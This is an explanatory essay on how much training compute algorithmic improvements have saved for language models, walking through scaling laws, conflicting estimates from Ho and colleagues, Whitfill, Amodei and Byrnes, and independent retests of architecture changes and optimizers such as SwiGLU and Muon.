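# How Much Training Compute Have Algorithmic Improvements Saved?

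## What is a compute multiplier, and what is the disagreement about?

Training a language model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Hundreds of papers since then have reported ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to match an old one. People who follow the field closely disagree about the total savings, and their estimates can differ by a factor of fifty or more.

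The disagreement appeared in a late 2024 comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum where AI is often discussed. Nathan Helm-Burger, whose essay *A path to human autonomy* had mentioned Transformer improvements "in the realm of 1000x", said that everything published since the Transformer's invention had together cut the compute needed for training by a factor of well over 1,000. Vladimir Nesov put the factor at 5 to 20. A training run that would need 10^24 operations with the methods of 2017 would need fewer than 10^21 with current methods by Helm-Burger's estimate, and between 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 by Nesov's.

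### Training compute

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to improve its predictions over a huge body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It doesn't measure time or money, since a badly run data centre can take twice as long to perform the same number of operations.

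Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the estimate that most people use. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then has to work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much, so four more. Hence:

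training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, but this was a small share of the total for the models that Kaplan and colleagues studied. As an example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP for that training run. Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25, but Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match is not an independent test.

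Llama 3.1 405B is a dense Transformer, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the compute estimate counts only those.

Training also comes in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as the stage in which developers feed a model massive amounts of varied data to give it broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers or correct solutions to mathematical problems. Most attempts to measure compute savings focus on pretraining, partly because developers publish so little about the compute they use for post-training.

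### Loss and scaling laws

The usual score for pretraining is the model's loss on text it did not train on. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 2.33 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Loss falls with compute in a fairly regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, gives the basic form:

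L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to training runs. Subtracting the floor and plotting the rest on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α.

The exponent is small, so large increases in compute produce only small reductions in loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the constants from a 2022 fit by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. With those constants, a training run of 10^21 FLOP ends at a loss of about 2.33, and doubling the compute lowers the loss to about 2.26.

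That 2022 work also introduced the Chinchilla rule. Pearce and Song point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) that, under the factor-of-six formula, a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. The Chinchilla rule is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion as the budget grows. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using most of any increase to add parameters.

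### The multiplier, with numbers

Suppose an old method reaches some loss with 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a model of about 2.9 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens. A new method reaches the same loss with 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The compute multiplier is the old compute divided by the new, or 2. Anson Ho and colleagues call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

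A developer with the new method can still spend the full 10^21. The resulting model is then as good as one trained with the old method on 2 × 10^21. That larger number is the effective compute, which is the training compute times the multiplier. Under the Chinchilla constants, the loss falls from 2.33 to 2.26.

The same arithmetic converts the multipliers in the LessWrong disagreement into losses. For a run of 10^21 FLOP that would otherwise end at a loss of 2.33, a multiplier of 20 would lower the loss to about 2.09, and a multiplier of 1,000 would lower it to about 1.91. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, so an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the multiplier by about 10% at this scale.

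So far the multiplier has been a single number, which assumes that the improvement is scale-independent, meaning that it reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho explains this assumption in *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. On a graph of performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, the old and new methods each have a curve. In the simple case, the new curve is the old one shifted towards less compute. The horizontal gap between the curves is the saving, and it is equally wide for a tiny experiment and for the largest training run in the world.

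The new line may instead have a different slope, which makes the improvement scale-dependent. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens as compute increases, and a method that saves a factor of 2 in a small experiment might save a factor of 16 in a run a million times larger. The lines can also cross, in which case the new method looks worse than the old one until the run is large enough.

To cover both cases, Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C) rather than a number, such that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. When the lines are parallel, f is constant. If the old method levels off and never reaches the target, the multiplier is undefined, or informally infinite.

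### Four choices behind any total

Measuring a saving requires choosing an old method to compare with, a measure of performance, a training run size, and a rule for which changes count. Different choices can change the total by a factor of ten or more, even when people agree about every experiment.

The saving depends on the old method, or baseline, used for comparison. The baseline might be the LSTM, the recurrent neural network that was standard for language modelling before the Transformer; the 2017 Transformer; or GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which already had a few of the later refinements. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 compared with the older designs in their data, with a wide margin of error (3.3 to 46). If the factors multiply, a 20-fold saving since the 2017 Transformer becomes about 140-fold when measured from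 those older designs.

The baseline affects growth rates even more. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute. The models' multiplier grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with an LSTM, but stays at 2, a growth rate of zero, when the same models are compared with a dense Transformer.

Loss is the cleaner measure of performance, but it can only compare models that share a test text and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It is also a poor basis for comparing models with different training data, since a model tends to do well on text that resembles its own training data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han wanted to vary the data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), so they used the combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, and looked for the smallest compute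 budget at which a new recipe or dataset matched the old score. Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but they are noisier, and Patel and Han say that a different set of benchmarks would have given different multipliers.

A compute multiplier based on capability can differ widely between developers, even in the same period, so an estimate has to specify which developer it applies to. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5, while techniques particular to one developer change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61.

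The compute multiplier depends on scale whenever the two scaling curves have different slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared small LSTMs and Transformers, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Both numbers come from the same pair of curves, and neither applies to a frontier model, which uses many orders of magnitude more compute than those experiments did.

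People also use the term inconsistently when it comes to which changes count, and the largest of these is better training data. Patel and Han compared public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, and found that newer recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 and newer data by a factor of 12. Their yearly rate for the two together works out to a factor of about 15 over the whole period. Someone who treats data as a separate input would report 3.7 from this experiment, while someone who only wants to know how much less compute the same result now takes would report 15.

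Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, raises the question of whether to count the teacher's training compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The multiplier appears to be above 30 only because this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also doesn't help a developer surpass the best existing model.

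Definitions also differ on whether using hardware more efficiently counts. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one step of the Transformer on a graphics chip, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, so its multiplier is 1 by the strict definition. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term for savings in money. In a 2025 passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a multiplier of 2 means getting a given coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million, and Amodei includes gains from running a model more efficiently on the same chips.

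Byrnes worries that this will lead to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend time waiting for each other, and its engineers then get it back to 60%. Somebody could count the recovery as a 1.5x algorithmic gain, even though the company's growth in compute already includes it.

Post-training is even harder to express as a compute multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Reasoning models also cost more each time someone uses them, which a figure for training compute doesn't include. Byrnes prefers not to express such changes as efficiency at all. One of his commenters objected that they obviously can be, since a small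 model with good post-training matches a much larger one without it. The commenter has a point if models are compared on a benchmark, but most of that gain would not show up in loss on ordinary text.

### How Helm-Burger and Nesov chose

Nesov defined his figure as the reduction in compute needed to reach the same perplexity on some test data. He excluded gains from hardware, scale and the Chinchilla rule, though Gundlach and colleagues count the last as an algorithmic gain. He read the lower end of his range off a chart in *Mamba* (2023), a paper about a rival to the Transformer. For comparison, the chart includes two Transformer recipes, GPT-3's and a stronger one with several later refinements, at sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. So the 5 in "5 to 20" measures improvement since GPT-3 rather than since 2017, and comes from small models. He thought mixture-of-experts designs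 would add another factor of about 2. The upper end, which he called speculation, allows for published methods that nobody has publicly tested at large scale.

Helm-Burger used the original Transformer as his baseline and meant the compute "it takes to get to a given capability level", but he didn't specify a scale. His list of improvements included data selection, FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic, better ways to split the work across many chips, and a post-training method for teaching models what people prefer. Nesov replied that half of these didn't affect the multiplier, which is correct under his own definition but mostly wrong under Helm-Burger's.

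Helm-Burger came to a similar view during the thread, writing that he and Nesov mostly agreed but were measuring against different things. He also acknowledged that he might be wrong about the improvements adding up to 1,000. Even under a generous definition, the listed improvements reach 1,000 only if they work in large training runs and add to one another. Nesov doubted both, partly because Llama 3.1 405B had kept up with its rivals using conventional methods.

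## Where do estimates of gains in the thousands come from?

Estimates in the thousands come from compounding a yearly rate of improvement over many years. If the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 1,024 after ten halvings, or 80 months. Counting from the Transformer's publication in June 2017, the gain would pass 1,000 in early 2024, the year of Helm-Burger and Nesov's exchange. Ho and colleagues estimated the 8-month halving time by fitting a formula to the results of 231 language models. Another often-cited figure, a factor of about 4 a year, is a guess by Dario Amodei.

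### The precedent in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how quickly the compute needed to train image-recognition programs fell. They compared later networks with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They trained public versions of the later networks and recorded how much compute each had used when it first matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, a factor of 1.68 a year.

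Even a direct measurement like this depends on training details. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the measured saving would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown made the training adjustments shrink more smoothly over time, which often made a newer network look 2 to 4 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy without meaningfully changing its own final accuracy.

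Hernandez and Brown thought their factor of 44 was too low. It only measures savings made after a capability exists, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with earlier systems. Nobody had scaled those systems up far enough to measure that saving. They argued that such unmeasured gains might be worth a factor of 100 or more, and suggested estimating them by extrapolating scaling laws.

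Epoch AI's later paper, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, does something close to this. It fits a formula modelled on scaling laws to about a hundred image-recognition models and estimates a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is nearly twice as fast as the 16 months from direct measurement, though the interval includes 16 months.

### How Ho and colleagues reached 22,000

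Ho and colleagues then applied the same approach to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 themselves. For 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and size of the training dataset. The losses were measured on three standard test texts, which were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. The main analysis used at most three models per paper, so that a few papers with many results wouldn't dominate, which removed about 50 of the 231.

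The starting point is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which has one term for model size and one for data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants, of which α and β set how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow.

A newer model can have a lower loss than this formula predicts for its size. Ho and colleagues captured that by replacing N and D with effective quantities that grow with the date:

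N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly growth rates. If b is 0.9, a training token is equivalent to about 2.5 (e^0.9) tokens a year earlier. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

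They tried around 90 variants of the formula and compared them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. They preferred a variant without the floor, E, because the data couldn't determine its value. The constants fitted for that variant in the first version of the paper, from March 2024, imply that a is about 0.06 and b about 0.9. Adding them gives 0.96, and 0.693 / 0.96 is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The paper reports a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The small difference comes from rounding and from resampling the data.

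The version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* published at the NeurIPS conference later that year changed the estimates to 6.1 months from the preferred formula and 7.5 months from all the variants pooled. It kept the headline figure of about 8 months, but with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months.

The cumulative figure follows from the 7.5 months. From 2014 to 2023 is nine years, or 108 months, which is enough time for 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Small changes in the halving time have a large effect on this total:

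| Halving time | Where it comes from | Saving per year | Saving over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | Fast end of the first interval | 6.3 | 17 million |
| 7.5 months | Published version, all variants | 3.0 | 22,000 |
| 8.4 months | First version | 2.7 | 7,400 |
| 14.3 months | Slow end of the first interval | 1.8 | 190 |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7 | 110 |
| 22.5 months | Slow end of the published interval | 1.4 | 28 |

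So the same 231 models are compatible with both a 28-fold total gain and one in the millions. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to doubt the fastest halving times, which imply absurdly large totals, but they offer no similar argument against the slow ones.

They were also cautious about the 22,000 figure, which they called a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data shows a saving of 22,000, or even 10,000, because researchers in 2014 didn't train language models with the enormous amounts of compute that such a comparison would need. As a check, they looked for later models that matched the loss of a given earlier model. Models at the level of Megatron-LM, from 2019, gave a halving time of 11.7 months, and models at the level of ALiBi, a slightly later design, gave 16.6 months. Over nine years, those rates would produce total savings of about 600-fold and 90-fold. Each trend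 rests on only a few models, though, so they don't refute the faster rate.

Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period that better methods produced the 22,000-fold saving, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, slightly under two-thirds of that growth came from using more compute, and the rest came from better methods.

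They also split the improvement in perplexity among its causes using Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to more compute and data, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. Algorithms account for about 32% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2018 Transformer, but only 7% of the improvement from that Transformer to GPT-3.

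### What the date stands for

The formula uses the date to stand in for everything that made newer models better, rather than identifying individual improvements, and it's difficult to find named changes that account for the total. In the published version, the Transformer accounts for a factor of 9.6. The Chinchilla rule accounts for another factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of its time, according to a separate calculation in the paper. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 20 to 40, which leaves a factor of about 600 to 1,100 without a named cause.

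Some of the remainder may not be algorithmic at all. The formula can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. A model also predicts more accurately when it can read more of the preceding text, and the length of text that models read grew over the period. By Ho and colleagues' rough calculation, this could have lowered losses by 10 to 60% as much as the whole algorithmic trend did. (One could call longer contexts an algorithmic improvement too, but few people have them in mind when they cite the 8 months.)

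A more basic problem is that newer models also tend to use more training compute. If every model from 2023 were larger than every model from 2018, no formula could show whether the newer ones were better because of their size or their methods. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, pointed out that the actual data after 2018 include many models of different sizes and dates, which should in principle make it possible to separate the two effects. But the commenter agreed that the correlation between date and compute makes the results very noisy, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* lists this correlation among its main limitations.

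The noise makes the fit imprecise. Neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself; only their sum is. When Ho and colleagues excluded Transformers, keeping a little over half of the models, they got a similar halving time of 8.8 months, but with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse. Data from before 2017 are also sparse, yet the years 2014 to 2016 contribute a factor of about 28 to the 22,000. The remaining factor of about 780 is the starting point for estimating the saving since the Transformer.

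Ho and colleagues also assume that a year of progress saves the same factor at every scale. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) similarly points out that their method averages over different levels of performance, using a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Formulas whose exponents change over time fit the 231 models about equally well, so the data can't show whether the assumption holds. The assumption could matter a lot, since two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the largest runs of 2025, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*.

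### Whitfill's objection

The formula also assumes that all labs have equally good methods in a given year. Parker Whitfill finds this hard to believe in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), since it would mean that a university group in 2025 had methods as good as Anthropic's. Random differences between labs would do little harm, but the quality of a lab's methods is probably correlated with the size of its training runs, because labs choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

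Whitfill works out the consequences in a simplified case that ignores the loss floor and the number of parameters. Taking logarithms gives:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − c(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here c is how much the logarithm of the loss falls each year with the dataset held fixed, and ε is how far ahead of the average for its year a lab is. The rate of algorithmic progress is c / β. Ho and colleagues couldn't observe ε, so their fit leaves it out.

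If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, data will look more useful than it is, so the estimate of β will be too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. The bias goes the other way if labs with good methods train on less data, for instance because they can already beat their rivals with a modest dataset. Whitfill thinks either is possible.

In simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes, Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of the dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much labs are assumed to differ, but the error can be large in either direction.

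Whitfill compares two estimates of the exponent β. Experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Using 0.37 instead of 0.04 in c / β makes the estimated rate of progress about nine times lower. This reduces the cumulative factor to its ninth root, from 22,000 to about 3. By this calculation, nine years of better methods, including the Transformer, saved less compute than Nesov's lowest estimate.

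That correction looks much too big. In Whitfill's simplified equation, selection alone could lower β from 0.37 to 0.04 only if a lab with ten times as much data as its contemporaries used each token about eight times less efficiently, and it's hard to see why labs would differ in that way. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap between the exponents and suggested a more ordinary explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and within much of that range the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann have similar slopes, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether the exponent is small or large. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The simulations are the more convincing part of the critique, because they show that the true rate could be well above or below the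 estimate even if Ho and colleagues did everything else right.

Ho accepted much of this. In the February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Ho called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and gave the 2024 estimate as a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. Updated data had widened the interval, and a bug that Whitfill found in the code had made little difference to the numbers. At 1.5 a year, the bottom of the interval, nine years of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 38.

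Ho still thinks that progress is fast. Partly because of estimates from benchmark scores, Ho's best guess is now a factor of 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho holds this guess loosely and says it might change from one day to the next. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, are almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year implies a saving of about a million-fold. Ho finds this odd, because the two designs aren't different enough for algorithms alone to plausibly explain it. Ho suspects that better data and scale-dependent improvements explain most of the saving, but isn't sure that the numbers add up even then.

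### Amodei's factor of 4 a year

Amodei's number comes from experience inside AI companies rather than from a dataset. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he said that every frontier company regularly discovers compute multipliers, most of them about 1.2x, some about 2x, and every once in a while one of about 10x. He cited a rate of 1.68x a year from a paper his team published in 2020, which is Hernandez and Brown's rate. He thought that progress had probably sped up a lot since then, and guessed that the rate was now "maybe ~4x/year". If the gains multiply, one 2x multiplier and four 1.2x multipliers in a year would be enough to reach that rate, because 2 × 1.2^4 is about 4.1.

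Byrnes found the passage baffling. Amodei has worked on Transformer language models for at least seven years, and a fourfold gain every year for seven years compounds to about 16,000x. Byrnes doesn't insist on that exact number, but argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Amodei must believe in a total gain of at least 3,000x or so. If "every once in a while" means three times ever, the very large multipliers, at 10x each, come to 1,000x on their own. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have probably produced a gain of less than 10x.

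One commenter replied that Amodei was estimating the current rate and never said it had been 4 the whole time. Byrnes reworded the essay slightly but kept the 3,000. He would be surprised if progress were much faster today than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements left to find. The commenter suggested that Amodei might cite the growing number of researchers and perhaps some help from AI, but gave the first reason only a little weight and the second probably none.

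The commenter has the better reading of the text. Amodei wrote "today" and contrasted the 4 with a slower rate from 2020. Later in the essay he does call 4 a year the historical trend, but the years he mentions are 2023 and 2024. If his figures are right, applying 1.68 a year from 2018 to 2022 and 4 a year for the next two years gives 1.68^5 × 4^2, or about 210. That is far below 3,000 but also far above 10, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. Amodei has seen many unpublished results, but he didn't list the multipliers or say how anyone had measured them.

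It's also unclear whether the 4 includes better hardware. Amodei gives this figure right after saying that the 1.68 leaves out efficiency and hardware, and he says that new generations of hardware shift the cost curve in the same way as better algorithms. Byrnes's worry about double counting therefore also applies to new chips. Suppose a new chip can handle less precise arithmetic, and engineers adapt the training method to it, which makes training 1.3 times cheaper. Amodei might count this as a compute multiplier, although it would already be included as better hardware in any trend of computation per dollar.

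Double counting of chip prices can explain only part of the gap. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation available per dollar grows by about 30% a year. Dividing the fourfold annual gain by 1.3 leaves a gain of about 3.1-fold a year, which still compounds to about 2,600-fold over seven years.

Using the chips more fully doesn't add much either. Another commenter collected figures for the share of peak chip speed that large training runs achieved: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The net improvement is less than a factor of 2, however many separate fixes engineers made.

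Byrnes also offers a check that avoids most of these problems, although it uses dollars instead of FLOP. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reports that nanochat, his small open-source model, cost $73 to train, about 600 times less, and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of 100 for everything else, including better data, or about 1.9 per year over seven years. This is slightly faster than Hernandez and Brown's rate but well below Ho and colleagues' factor of 3 per year. But GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the comparison would miss any savings that appear only in larger training runs.

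## Do the gains reported in single papers survive a fair retest?

Because a fit to historical data can't show which changes saved compute, researchers retest changes one at a time to check whether each saves as much as its inventors reported. In a fair retest, they train models with the old and new methods on the same data and put equal effort into finding good settings for both. Most retested gains were smaller than reported, and many disappeared. In models of up to about a billion parameters, the best new optimizers cut training compute by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, while papers had often claimed a factor of 2.

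### Helm-Burger's examples

Some of the methods on Helm-Burger's list have very large reported gains that have little to do with pretraining a language model. JEST, a 2024 data-selection method from Google DeepMind, selects batches of examples that an already trained model does well on and the new model still does poorly on. The JEST paper reports needing 10 times less computation, but for models that learn to match images with captions. GrokFast amplifies the slowly changing part of the training signal. Its paper reports a speedup of more than 50 times for grokking, a delayed jump from memorising examples to learning the rule behind them, which researchers mostly study in small models on tasks like modular arithmetic. Neither figure should be included when multiplying together the compute savings for language models.

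SwiGLU has held up much better. Each layer of a Transformer contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU replaces the first two steps with:

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(xW) × (xV)

Here x is the input, W and V are matrices, and Swish is a smoother version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The block multiplies the two results number by number, so each can scale the other up or down.

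*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested SwiGLU in a model with 223 million parameters. SwiGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 without adding parameters or operations. The baseline's loss had been 2.182 an eighth of the way through training. If it then fell by the same amount with each doubling of training, SwiGLU's advantage was worth about 35% more training. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because loss curves flatten. SwiGLU is now standard in models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, so this is roughly the gain that one of the most successful changes on the list gives in a small model.

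### Retests of Transformer designs

SwiGLU was one of more than 40 changes in that retest, and most of the others didn't help. Most of the helpful changes were small adjustments, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the retest. This suggests that some gains depend on the details of one team's code. SwiGLU's inventor, Noam Shazeer, co-authored the retest, so SwiGLU's later adoption elsewhere is more reassuring than the retest alone. To rule out mistakes in their own versions, Narang and colleagues wrote to the creators of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

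The retest used the same training settings for every design, which could be unfair to designs that need different ones. As a check, the researchers tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies a single layer repeatedly. The best one lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182 after the same number of steps. They argue that a truly useful change should work without special settings. That seems too strict, since a developer spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run would adjust a few settings to save 10%. Some gains are therefore probably larger than the retest found but smaller than the original papers reported.

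Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer changes and a larger model of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to see how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance. Of 19 changes, six seemed to help, seven made no clear difference and six did harm. Some of 19 changes can be expected to look helpful by luck, and after a correction for this only two improvements remained. With one of them, HybridNorm, training broke down from all three starting points at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, had raised the average score at 1.2 billion parameters from 48.3% to 49.2%.

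They also found cases where loss was a poor measure of a model's usefulness. Replacing one function inside the attention mechanism with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the benchmark average by 16 percentage points. A compute multiplier based on loss would not reflect most of that drop.

### Retests of optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of text into adjustments to the model's parameters. AdamW, the standard optimizer for years, works on each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of the parameter's gradient (how the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly) and uses them to set the next adjustment.

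*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten rivals to AdamW and the speedups over it that their inventors claimed. Eight of the claimed speedups are 2x, one is 1.4x and one is 3x. A training run can usually use only one optimizer, so these speedups generally can't be multiplied together, which would give a factor of more than 1,000.

To test such claims, they compared AdamW with ten other optimizers in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, keeping changes that lowered the loss, until no further change helped. For the largest model, they mostly extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's losses and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each other optimizer's loss. Because each comparison used models of the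 same size, the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of training compute.

No rival to AdamW reduced training compute by more than a factor of 1.4. The best rivals saved a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 in the smallest models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, their lower loss also no longer led to better benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.2 and Muon, the best-known rival, averaged 67.0. Much of the claimed factor of 2 had come from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many optimizer papers had used GPT-3's settings, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, could make AdamW up to twice as fast in a 100-million-parameter model.

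Helm-Burger's list also includes an optimizer, AdEMAMix, which they didn't test. AdamW's average of past gradients mostly covers the last ten steps or so. AdEMAMix adds a second average that can reach back about ten thousand steps. Its inventors reported in 2024 that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with AdEMAMix needed 101 billion tokens to do as well as an AdamW model did with 197 billion, an almost twofold saving.

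The independent evidence on AdEMAMix is fairly good, but it comes from training with unusually small batches. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), AdEMAMix did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because the most carefully tuned experiments in that paper used at most 0.1 million tokens per batch, while their own used at least 0.4 million. Small batches give noisier gradients, so averaging gradients over many steps, as AdEMAMix does, helps more. *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026) also tests AdEMAMix with small batches, of about 65,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on batches of 16 million tokens, according to *Dion* (2025), and a method that helps mainly by reducing noise might well save less compute at that batch size.

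### Muon

Muon adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole. The matrix of proposed adjustments combines several independent directions of different strengths, and a few strong ones usually dominate. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so that the model also learns along the weaker ones. If the proposed adjustment is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, Muon replaces M with UVᵀ.

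Computing this exactly would be slow. Muon instead shrinks the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, and then repeats the following step, usually five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each step changes a strength s to 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵. A strength of 0.1 grows to 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1. The strengths end up only approximately equal, but that seems to be good enough.

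The claim of a factor of 2 comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that Muon's advantage faded as they trained larger models on more tokens. Some weights were growing too large, which the team fixed with weight decay, a method that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In their scaling experiments, the corrected version matched AdamW with about 52% of the training compute, a multiplier of 1.9. The team also used it to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model, with roughly 10^23 FLOP. Moonlight did better than earlier models that had used more compute, but those models also differed in their data and design.

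Wen and colleagues measured a much lower factor, 1.1, and expected it to fall further. A scaling law fitted to 16 of their runs predicts that Muon would end slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They point out that Liu and colleagues only considered the amount of data recommended by the Chinchilla rule. This can't explain the whole gap, because Muon's advantage in Wen and colleagues' tests generally increased with more data.

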